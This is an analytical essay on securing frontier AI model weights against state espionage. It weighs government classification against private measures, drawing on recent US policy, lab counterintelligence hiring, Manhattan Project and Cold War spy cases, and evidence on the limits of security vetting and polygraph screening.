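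The proposal moves away from private ownership of buildings. The Defense or Energy Department would first fund small sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could take in a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale SL5 centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. A company could still own its weights while the government housed and guarded them, but in practice this would differ little from a classified project.

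IFP also supports the sceptics on one point, saying that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. That includes government sites, so moving the weights into one today would not by itself provide SL5.

### What Washington has ordered and done

The middle position became official American policy on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the memorandum concerns getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers, but one paragraph deals with protecting the technology. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA until 3 October 2026 to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. They were to work through the NSA's AI Security Center.

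The possible forms of state help closely follow the middle position and include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting, security research that companies can't do alone, better protection for data centres and the kind of technical support that defence suppliers get. Help with vetting may matter most for foreign employees, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues. Trump also ordered a plan for high-security computing facilities, but for the government's own use.

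The memorandum's public text does not order companies' weights to be classified, but it provides for a classified annex, due by 3 September, so outsiders can't rule out that some measures go further. Companies may also hesitate to accept help from such a powerful customer. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can switch off or secretly alter AI the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

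An executive order signed three days earlier set up another voluntary arrangement. Developers may give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* explains that agencies may not turn this into a licensing system. By late August the NSA had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. Testing what a model can do is different from testing the security of its weights. If the access involved copying weights onto government machines, they could be stolen from those machines too.

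The clearest example of help since June concerns distillation, which the memorandum names. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a public warning, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies named six Chinese companies and described how these firms hide the origin of their queries by using resellers of access to American models. They advised laboratories to watch for unusual patterns of use, to alter answers to suspected copiers slightly so that the answers are less useful as training data, and to share information with one another. The people RAND interviewed had found that this sort of specific, unclassified information was missing. The three agencies often issue joint warnings, though, and might have issued this one without the memorandum.

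In December 2026 information went the other way, when leading AI companies told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use and the NSA issued advice to agencies, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said he had been briefed but could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The episode did not involve model weights, but it suggests that private companies and agencies can handle a sensitive finding together while the companies keep their research.

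All of this consists of warnings, model tests and disclosures. Vetting a laboratory's staff or attacking its network would normally happen out of public view, so the public record can't show how much the partnerships have done.

### What laboratories have copied

Laboratories have adopted some of the state's methods. In 2025 the Financial Times described OpenAI's system of "information tenting", in which only people formally "read in" to a project may see or discuss it. The term "read in" and the practice both come from security clearances. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* relays the newspaper's report that the company developed sensitive projects in isolated offline environments, and that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds from the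 same reporting that OpenAI put fingerprint readers around its offices and blocked outside connections unless someone approved them.

By November 2026 the copying had spread to other companies and included hiring intelligence officers. According to another Financial Times report, summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI also walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

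The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that dedicated counterintelligence jobs are new at AI companies, according to Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks hiring. Most pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, well above government salaries. A former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm says demand exceeds the supply of experienced people. Companies can therefore hire people with much of the skill that advocates of classification attribute to the state, though they may be hiring them from the agencies that would have to protect a classified project.

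Ordinary staff learn some counterintelligence skills through training. OpenAI has presented employees with a scenario in which a stranger with a child at a playground makes small talk, gradually asks about their work, and turns out to be a spy. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports similar warnings at Anthropic and Google.

It is harder to tell how well these measures work. In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (The Indian Express), five people familiar with OpenAI's practices say that staff had raised concerns since before the end of 2022, and that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. That fits poorly with the strict tenting described in 2025, unless the complaints are mostly older or the tents covered only a few projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily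 in security. According to one of the sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026. Such a large move suggests that the company can act quickly and that it had a lot left to fix.

A former officer who joins a laboratory can still recognise an attempt to recruit a colleague, but no longer has the state's legal powers or current intelligence reports. The laboratory still depends on the government for both.

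## How well wartime and Cold War weapons secrets were kept

Advocates of a government AI project often want to model it on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet intelligence obtained the design of the bomb even though the programme was one of the most closely guarded in American history. But one theft proves little about state secrecy in general, because failures get more publicity than successes.

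It is fairer to choose cases by a rule. A case counts here if a government expected the technology to bring a decisive military advantage or a route to nuclear weapons, officials had placed it under formal secrecy rules, and enough has since come out to tell roughly who obtained it. Four cases that qualify are the atomic bomb, Britain's breaking of the German Enigma cipher, American stealth aircraft before their unveiling, and the uranium centrifuges of the European company URENCO. The bomb and the centrifuges have a reputation as failures of secrecy, and the other two as successes. The rule leaves out secrets that are still secret and thefts that nobody has discovered, so these cases can't yield a success rate, but they can show what made a secret easier or harder to keep.

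### How the Manhattan Project guarded its work

In 1940 a committee of American scientists got most of their colleagues to withhold papers on uranium fission, the splitting of atoms that powers atomic bombs. The Army took over the bomb programme in 1942 and built a much larger security system, parts of which later became standard in government. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes that system.

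The Manhattan Project relied first on compartmentation. Staff worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers divided the blueprints for the production plants so that no recipient saw the whole, and split orders for raw materials among suppliers so that nobody could guess their purpose. Managers at one uranium plant gave workers a plausible but false account of what the plant made. The Chicago laboratory worked on reactors, and Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bomb. When the two needed to exchange data, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and the heads of both laboratories drew up a written agreement on what the laboratories could share and which named people could share it.

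In June 1943 the government asked American editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Censors read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips. Compliance was voluntary, and editors did not always comply. Several Tennessee newspapers ran a story that mentioned a local plant was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. At Los Alamos, officials inspected every letter in or out, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*.

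Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly become scarce. He took this as a clue that the Allies were secretly working on an atomic bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin. According to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, Soviet intelligence had already heard in September 1941 of the idea of a bomb.

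Project leaders relaxed vetting when it conflicted with speed. Because trained scientists were scarce, the leaders weighed the risk a person posed against what he could contribute. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, might still be connected with the Communist Party, and listed replacing him as one option. Groves ordered the clearance anyway in July, calling Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project". He later admitted that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him. Oppenheimer is not among the known spies, so the risk seems to have been worth taking, but the case shows that a government can overlook a failed check when it badly needs the person.

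The project also had its own counterintelligence detachment, whose agents posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the official history's totals of over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached someone without authorisation, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 cases of suspected sabotage. Most of the 1,500 were apparently careless talk. When clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

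Counterintelligence had some success at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, where investigators identified employees who were passing information to Soviet contacts. The laboratories dismissed them, and the Army drafted some of them into jobs where they could do little harm. At Los Alamos, the guards caught no spies. The National Counterintelligence Center dates the discovery of spying there to the late summer of 1945, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb design. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, dates it later, writing that the security services missed the spying for the first five years of the atomic age.

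The secrecy slowed the Americans too. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month because he found compartmentation unbearable. Leo Szilard, the policy's fiercest critic, told Congress after the war that the project could have had its uranium-235 eighteen months earlier if people who knew different parts of the problem had been able to talk. Groves, the policy's author, thought compartmentation made scientists more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Neither claim can be tested. James Franck, another physicist, conceded that the Army had to be strict, but said it had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

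### The spies who got through

Klaus Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. He received British clearance for atomic work in 1941, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history blog, and offered his services to Soviet intelligence later that year. When he went to America with a British team in 1943, Groves accepted an assurance that Britain had cleared every member of the team. American security therefore depended on how well Britain had vetted them.

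At Los Alamos, Fuchs helped design the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates, and he knew as much about it as anyone. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb. He also told it that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, a serious problem for bomb designers that Soviet scientists could not discover for themselves because they had no plutonium. After the war he moved to Harwell, the British atomic research centre. *Klaus Fuchs*, by MI5, the British security service, reports that MI5 reviewed his record there, including old allegations of communism, and found nothing incriminating. He kept spying until 1949, when Venona, an American project to decode Soviet messages, exposed him.

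Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. His material on implosion was less detailed than Fuchs's but confirmed it. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who worked on implosion at Los Alamos, had his wife pass what he learned to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Greenglass later said he had been "young, stupid, and immature" but "a good Communist". After the war Soviet intelligence offered to pay his tuition at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research, but the university rejected him.

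George Koval was a trained agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him, sent him on engineering courses and in August 1944 posted him to Oak Ridge, the uranium-processing site in Tennessee. His job was to track the site's polonium, an element used in the device that starts the bomb's chain reaction. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, he told the Soviets how much polonium Oak Ridge produced and that it was going to Los Alamos. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), a review in a CIA journal of a book about him, says he had received no more than "the most cursory background check". That is hard to reconcile with the claim in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that the FBI rigorously checked every one of the nearly 129,000 people the Manhattan Project employed at its peak.

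Historians know some of the other spies only by their codenames. Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who worked on the bomb's firing circuits, also spied at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) recounts that an informant led the FBI to him in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union, but that historians confirmed his spying only in 2019. A theft can evidently stay hidden from the public for more than seventy years, even when officials have long known about it.

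Compartmentation limited some of the damage. The laboratory's historians think that Seborer saw only part of the project and that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful. Compartmentation could not limit what Fuchs learned, because people designing something have to know how it fits together. Los Alamos was the most sensitive site, but in one respect it was among the more open. Oppenheimer had insisted on free communication inside the laboratory, as the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* notes, and senior scientists there could attend lectures on the project's main problems.

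No German or Japanese spy is known to have penetrated the Manhattan Project. All three countries faced the same guards, badges and censors, so something else must explain why only the Soviet Union succeeded. The Department of Energy points to sympathy for communism. The American Communist Party had thousands of members, many of them highly educated, and most of the atomic spies volunteered out of conviction and took no money. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass worked at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another. The Soviet Union also put enormous resources into spying and, as an ally, had a large official staff in the United States. Germany had neither advantage, so the failure of its spies is weaker evidence of strong American security than it first appears.

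### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The Department of Energy estimates that spying brought that date forward by at least 12 to 18 months. An article from the Federation of American Scientists gives a figure of about two years "according to some estimates", but doesn't cite them. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to estimate, because Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves.

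The Soviets had to redo the work partly because the people who received the secrets didn't trust them. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that a British report on how to build an atomic bomb reached Moscow in October 1941 but went unused, because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the Soviet project, first saw the report about a year later. He had to hide the source of his knowledge from his colleagues, who attributed it to unusually good intuition.

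The Soviet Union copied the American plutonium bomb design, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, which took most of the effort. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. Technical problems closed the first production reactor for a year. Soviet searchers had earlier found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. This lucky find may have been worth nearly as much as years of espionage.

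Gordin agrees in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the shortage of uranium and the ruined Soviet economy slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. Groves had secretly secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. In November 1945 he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. He was right about the obstacles but underestimated how fast Stalin could force the country past them. As late as September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Outsiders who knew fewer secrets tended to give shorter, more accurate estimates. Groves knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project but seems to have left it out of his forecast. A government that relies on secrecy for its lead can therefore badly misjudge how long the lead will last.

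By these estimates, perfect secrecy would have kept the United States the only nuclear power for perhaps one or two more years. Groves could have called that a success. In Wellerstein's account, well-informed generals wanted secrecy to delay a rival's bomb and make it more expensive, and did not expect it to prevent the bomb forever. One or two years is also roughly the lead that Aschenbrenner thinks developers would need to make superintelligence safe. But if Szilard was right that compartmentation delayed the American bomb by eighteen months, it lost the Americans about as much time as spying saved the Soviet Union.

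### Enigma, stealth aircraft and URENCO

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on Polish work, read many of the radio messages that the German armed forces enciphered with Enigma machines. Thousands of people worked there, yet most of the British public first learned of the codebreaking in 1974, from a former officer's memoir. Germany did not find out during the war, although its navy investigated suspicious losses more than once and blamed other causes. To hide their source, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy they had located from decoded messages before attacking it, so that its crew would think the plane had found them.

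Britain failed to keep its wartime codebreaking secret from the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park for a time, passed decoded German messages to Soviet intelligence. He probably also gave Moscow its first news of the atomic project. Britain kept its codebreaking, and America its atomic project, secret from the enemies they were fighting, but sympathisers inside both programmes passed information to the Soviet Union, which was then an ally.

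Lockheed's F-117, the first combat aircraft designed around stealth, had a shape and coatings that reflected very little radar energy. It first flew in 1981, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. For years its pilots flew only at night, from a remote base in Nevada. But the Pentagon had announced in 1980 that it could build such aircraft, and Lockheed's engineers had drawn on a Soviet physicist's published theory of how radar waves scatter, so the government was hiding only a working design and how to make it.

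In 1984 an engineer at Northrop, which was developing a stealth bomber, tried to sell documents to the Soviet Union to pay his debts, but the buyers he met were FBI agents. There is no public evidence that a rival obtained the F-117's design before the United States unveiled the plane. Soviet intelligence files are mostly closed, though, so the success in keeping that design secret is less certain than the failures.

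URENCO, a joint enterprise of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate out the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. A treaty committed the three governments to protecting the technology. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a private Dutch engineering firm that did work for URENCO's Dutch partner. He had only a limited clearance, but in 1974 he translated secret German centrifuge documents because he knew the languages. A suspicious colleague reported him, with little effect. At the end of 1975 Khan left for Pakistan with knowledge of the designs and the firms that supplied the parts.

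Khan had offered his help to Pakistan after India's nuclear test of 1974, so his first motive seems to have been patriotic. He later sold centrifuge technology abroad. Even with the material he took, Pakistan needed most of a decade to produce weapons-grade uranium. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan free so that it could watch him. If that is true, counterintelligence officers identified the right man and still let him take the technology.

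The URENCO case counts against the idea that secrecy law makes a private company secure. The formal rules covered Khan, but his employer gave him work beyond his clearance. Lockheed was also a private company under state secrecy rules, and it apparently kept its design secret. None of the four cases includes a private firm that guarded a comparable secret without classification, so they can't show how much classification added to security. They do suggest that how strictly an employer applied the rules mattered a good deal.

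### Designs to rebuild and files to run

| Secret | People with access | Motive of known leakers | What the thief still had to do | Who obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Nearly 129,000 employees at peak, few of whom knew the purpose | Mostly communist conviction | Find uranium, build an industry and redo the science | Soviet Union |
| Breaking of Enigma | Thousands | Communist conviction | Very little: Germany could have changed its ciphers | Soviet Union, but not Germany |
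| Stealth aircraft | Thousands | Money, in an attempted sale | Master the materials and manufacture | No known rival before the unveiling |
| URENCO centrifuges | Staff of several firms in three countries | Patriotism at first, later also money | Buy or make precision parts and run the plant | Pakistan |

The number of people with access to a secret does little to explain whether it was kept. Thousands of people knew that the Allies had broken Enigma and kept it from Germany, while a handful of well-placed communist sympathizers passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Most of the spies who did serious damage acted out of conviction or national loyalty, at least at first, and high salaries at AI laboratories offer little protection against such people.

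Algorithmic insights resemble the bomb design because the people who improve them have to understand them, and a rival who steals them must still do much of the work. The Manhattan Project is therefore a fairly good guide to the effects of keeping such insights secret, including delaying rivals and causing complaints.

Stolen model weights differ from stolen weapons secrets because they are a finished product. The thief can find out within hours whether they are genuine by running them, so a suspicious official like Beria would have little reason to leave them unused. A technician who can read the whole weight file can also copy a model that he doesn't understand and could never have built, whereas a machinist like Greenglass could pass on only the part of the bomb he had seen.

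Computers are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but they are a much weaker obstacle to using what was stolen. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a country with any modern data centres can make some use of a stolen copy immediately. The delay that protected the United States after Fuchs, when the Soviet Union had the drawings but not the plutonium, would mostly disappear.

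Defenders of weights have one advantage that Groves lacked. Fuchs had to know the bomb's design to work on it, but a researcher can test a model through a controlled interface without being able to copy its weights. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories would not need direct read access to a frontier model's full weights, and that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Far fewer people could then leak the weights as Fuchs leaked the design. A company or a government could set up such an interface, which depends more on engineering than on secrecy law.

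Model weights may also need protecting for less time than wartime secrets did. Britain hid its breaking of Enigma from the public for about thirty years, but newer models soon overtake a frontier model. If a foreign service takes three years to place a spy in the right job, it may get only an old model unless the spy can keep copying new ones. But a model that can already automate AI research or help to build a weapon could still do so after better models had replaced it, so its weights would need protecting for longer.

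## What vetting catches and what it misses

The Manhattan Project admitted Klaus Fuchs on Britain's assurance and George Koval after hardly any check, so neither case is a fair test of modern security clearances. The United States has since built a much more thorough vetting system. It has also spent three decades studying Americans who spied anyway, many of whom that system had approved.

### From the questionnaire to continuous checks

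An applicant for a US clearance first fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Most of the questions go back seven or ten years. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who gave the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes the answers as basically everything a blackmailer would need. The government asks for them to learn who might be able to pressure the applicant. An applicant can leave out something damaging, but lying on the form is a crime, so prosecutors may have a charge to bring even when they can't prove spying.

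Investigators then compare the answers with records. Police and court files show arrests, credit reports show debts, and immigration and intelligence files may show foreign ties that the applicant left out. Records can't show a political belief that nobody wrote down, and a careful liar can avoid detection. The Washington Times (2008) reported on 11 Americans involved in espionage cases since 2000. Nine held clearances, and three of those nine had hidden parts of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied.

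Interviews can fill some of the gaps. An investigator questions the applicant and, for the higher clearances, former colleagues, neighbours and often an ex-spouse. These people may mention heavy drinking or unexplained money, if they noticed it and are willing to talk. The CIA, the NSA and some other agencies add a polygraph, in which an examiner asks questions while a machine records heart rate and other bodily reactions, but most clearance holders never take one. An official then weighs the whole file against written guidelines on matters such as money, alcohol, drugs and foreign connections.

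For decades, after granting a clearance, the government left most people alone until a full reinvestigation five or more years later. It has been replacing these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records for new entries and alert officials to them. Officials can therefore learn of a new debt or arrest sooner. Clearance holders must also report their foreign contacts, but the government depends on them to do so honestly. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer with a top-level clearance, worked as a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii. In 2011 he began an affair with a Chinese graduate student and passed her classified information. He changed her name to a man's on his disclosure forms.

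### Who became a spy, and when

Bishop is one of 209 people in a Defense Department database of Americans who committed espionage or related crimes. In 1986, after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker, the department set up the research centre that runs the database. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), by Katherine Herbig, is the latest public analysis. Herbig and her colleagues relied on press reports, court papers and books, so the database leaves out uncaught spies and those whose cases are still secret.

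Of the 209 spies, 138 held a clearance when they began spying, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. These totals can't show how often vetting fails, because people with access to secrets have more to sell, so cleared staff would make up much of any list of spies. The cleared workforce has numbered in the millions, so known spies are very rare among people who passed vetting. But nobody knows how many spies the same workforce would have contained without it.

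The 62 without clearances show that vetting only cleared staff leaves gaps. Twenty-one of them worked with somebody who had classified access, and ten relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a Washington transcription firm in 1985, had lost a cleared job at the FBI and gone through drug rehabilitation. The firm had lied to government inspectors about its security procedures and let him handle classified testimony he was supposed to destroy. He took a stack home and offered it to the Soviet Union. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake by vetting its researchers thoroughly but giving an unvetted contractor access to the server room.

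Herbig also recorded each person's strongest motive, which was money for 102 people, loyalty to another country or cause for 52, and resentment, usually about work, for 27. The atomic spies mostly acted from conviction, so the larger role of money here suggests that high salaries may offer some protection after all. Among those who began after 1989, though, money and divided loyalties were almost level, at 25 and 24. Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209, and all five began before 1980. Much of the clearance form is meant to find people whom a foreign service could blackmail, but the case files can't show whether coercion was rare because the questions were very effective or because blackmail was never the main danger.

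Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) report in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, an earlier report in the series, that "very few" people apply for access already intending to spy, though their summary gives no number. A quarter of the 150 spies they studied had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy. In the later data, half of those who began spying after 1989 were at least 40 when they started. An investigation of a new recruit, however good, can't uncover a decision to spy that he will make years later.

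Ten years earlier, Wood and Wiskoff (1992) had complained in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* that the government spent most heavily on screening newcomers, while the greater risk came from people who had held positions of trust for years. Continuous vetting belatedly addresses that complaint. AI laboratories may need a different balance between screening applicants and monitoring existing staff, because they are young and growing quickly. A foreign intelligence service that has only recently become interested in a laboratory has had little time to wait for the laboratory's staff to become unhappy, and may prefer to send an applicant.

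Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 per cent of spies had displayed at least one behaviour that the clearance guidelines treat as a concern. But many loyal clearance holders also display such behaviour, which Herbig and Wiskoff say can't predict espionage by itself.

Spying careers seem to be getting shorter, a trend Herbig calls heartening. Of the spies who began before 1980, 37 per cent lasted five years or more, compared with 26 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and 18 per cent of those who began later. Part of this decline is probably an illusion, because investigators need time to find the most successful spies. In 1992 Wood and Wiskoff knew of 48 people who had started in the 1980s or in 1990, only four of whom had spied for five years or more. By 2017 the database held 74 people who had started in the 1980s, and 19 of them had lasted that long. The most recent figures may rise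 in the same way.

### Four who stayed for years

John Walker handled codes as a Navy radioman and passed them to the Soviet Union for about 20 years. He already had his clearance when he began in the late 1960s, and he reportedly avoided a reinvestigation by putting a forged form in his file. After leaving the Navy, he kept supplying the Soviets through a friend and relatives who had their own access. The FBI arrested him in 1985 after his former wife reported him.

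Aldrich Ames, who worked on Soviet counterintelligence for the CIA, began selling the names of the agency's Soviet informants in 1985. He passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He is one of four spies in the database who made a million dollars or more, and he bought a house with cash. Investigators looking into the loss of the informants eventually found that he had made large bank deposits after meeting with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

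Robert Hanssen spied on and off from 1979 until 2001 while working for the FBI. The bureau never gave him a polygraph test. It identified him only after buying a file from a former Russian intelligence officer. The file contained a recording of Hanssen's voice and a bag with his fingerprints on it.

Ana Montes was the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, and she spied for Cuba for most of 17 years. Cuba recruited her in graduate school, before she joined the agency. In 1985 Cuban officers trained her in secret communications and gave her practice polygraphs. She passed a real one in 1994. Two years later a colleague reported a suspicion about her, and a security officer interviewed her without result. The same officer thought of her again in 2000, when he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. The FBI arrested her ten days after the attacks of 11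 September 2001, fearing she would pass on American war plans.

Routine vetting exposed none of the four. But these cases are famous because the spies lasted so long, and anyone an investigator turned away at the start would not be on the list. In a broader but still small count, Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six Americans who were screened while they were spying and kept their clearances. They add that the process was never designed to detect spying already under way.

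Vetting worked better in the case of Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994, after a costly divorce. He failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, which led investigators to examine his travel and finances and put him under surveillance. The FBI arrested him in November 1996, but by then he had given Russia the names of every CIA trainee he had worked with.

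A private laboratory could have acted on some of the clues that exposed these people. It can encourage staff to report worries about a colleague and ask those with access to the weights to agree to regular credit checks. But it could not have bought Hanssen's file from a Russian officer or learned that an unnamed Cuban agent existed. The state's advantage in those two cases was its intelligence about the other side, which it would have had whether or not the suspect held a clearance.

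### Ten spies among ten thousand

The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1999 and 2000 Congress expanded the department's polygraph programme from about 800 employees to about 20,000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Many scientists at the laboratories objected, and Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence.

The National Research Council's resulting report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), contains an example that applies to any screening test. Suppose an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, uses a polygraph with an accuracy score of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The reviewers thought this better than a real polygraph would achieve. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, it also flags 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16 per cent of them, so only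 about one flagged person in 200 is a spy.

If the agency makes the test less sensitive, the test flags only 39 loyal people, but eight spies pass. No setting avoids the problem, because loyal staff outnumber spies by about a thousand to one, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are spies.

The same error rates and the same proportion of spies can be applied to an AI laboratory with 2,000 staff, two of them spies.

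| Workforce | Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal staff flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, with 10 spies | Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| 10,000, with 10 spies | Strict about false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |
| 2,000, with 2 spies | Sensitive | 1.6 on average | 0.4 | About 320 |
| 2,000, with 2 spies | Strict about false alarms | 0.4 on average | 1.6 | About 8 |

With the sensitive setting, the laboratory would have to investigate about 320 loyal people or remove them from sensitive work, and it would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of missing at least one of its two spies. With the other setting, it would most likely catch neither. The proportion of spies is an assumption, and a laboratory targeted by several intelligence services might have more. Even with ten spies among the 2,000, only about one flagged person in 40 would be a spy.

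Two changes make false positives easier to manage. One is to test fewer people. If only 40 employees can reach the weights directly, the sensitive setting flags about six loyal ones, few enough for a security team to investigate properly. Limiting access therefore makes vetting work better, and it also leaves fewer people to recruit. The other is to test people who are already under some suspicion. If other evidence suggests a 10 per cent chance that someone is a spy, failing the same test raises it to about 36 per cent, which would justify a closer look but not dismissal.

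A trained spy may beat the polygraph, as Montes did. The National Research Council warned that mental or physical tricks can alter every bodily reaction the polygraph measures, and that the most dangerous people have the most reason to learn them. It added that doctors who screen for a rare disease usually have a more accurate second test for patients who test positive, but that no comparable test exists for people who fail a polygraph. It concluded that the polygraph is not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening their staff.

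Since 1988, federal law has barred most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff. Government vetting could therefore give a laboratory a test it can't lawfully run itself, but on this evidence the laboratory loses little without it. Background investigations have the same problem because spies are rare, but researchers haven't measured the investigations' error rates in the same way, so nobody can do the same calculation for them.

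### The theft of the vetting files

Vetting also leaves the government holding sensitive information about millions of people. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handled most federal background investigations, disclosed that intruders had copied the records of about 22 million people, along with many fingerprints. Ladish, like American officials, attributes the theft to Chinese state hackers. The stolen files included completed clearance forms, so a foreign intelligence service could search them for people with debts, troubled marriages or relatives abroad.

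The CIA kept its files in another database, which may have exposed officers working abroad under cover as State Department diplomats. Ladish says Chinese officials could look for diplomats who should have had an OPM file but did not, and conclude that they worked for the CIA. By his account, the United States then had to withdraw officers from several countries. He was retelling the story in a talk, and officials have said little about it publicly, so the number of officers China identified this way is uncertain.

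The breach matters for AI laboratories because clearing their staff would put the same kind of information into government files. A foreign service that wanted a model's weights could then learn from one theft which researchers had access and which of them needed money. The files already stolen probably include those of some former officials whom laboratories have hired for their security teams. A private vetting firm would hold fewer people's secrets, but it might guard them less well. A laboratory is safest if it keeps only the result of a check and destroys the answers, which a government can't easily do if it wants to compare new information with old.

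Since coercion is rare among known motives, the files stolen from OPM are probably more useful for choosing whom to offer money than for blackmail. No public case shows that China used them to recruit anyone, though a successful recruitment would normally stay secret.

### Deterrence and the cost of recruiting

Defenders of vetting can argue that a list of caught spies is the wrong evidence for judging it. Vetting may work mainly by discouraging applications from people who expect an investigator to find something, and by making recruits harder for foreign services to find. This is plausible, and would apply to a laboratory as much as to an agency.

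The direct evidence for polygraph screening is modest. Drawing on agency reports and indirect research, the National Research Council thought screening probably has some value for deterring violations, discouraging risky applicants and prompting confessions. It noted that these effects depend on people believing in the test, whether or not it is accurate. It also warned that managers who trust the test may relax other precautions.

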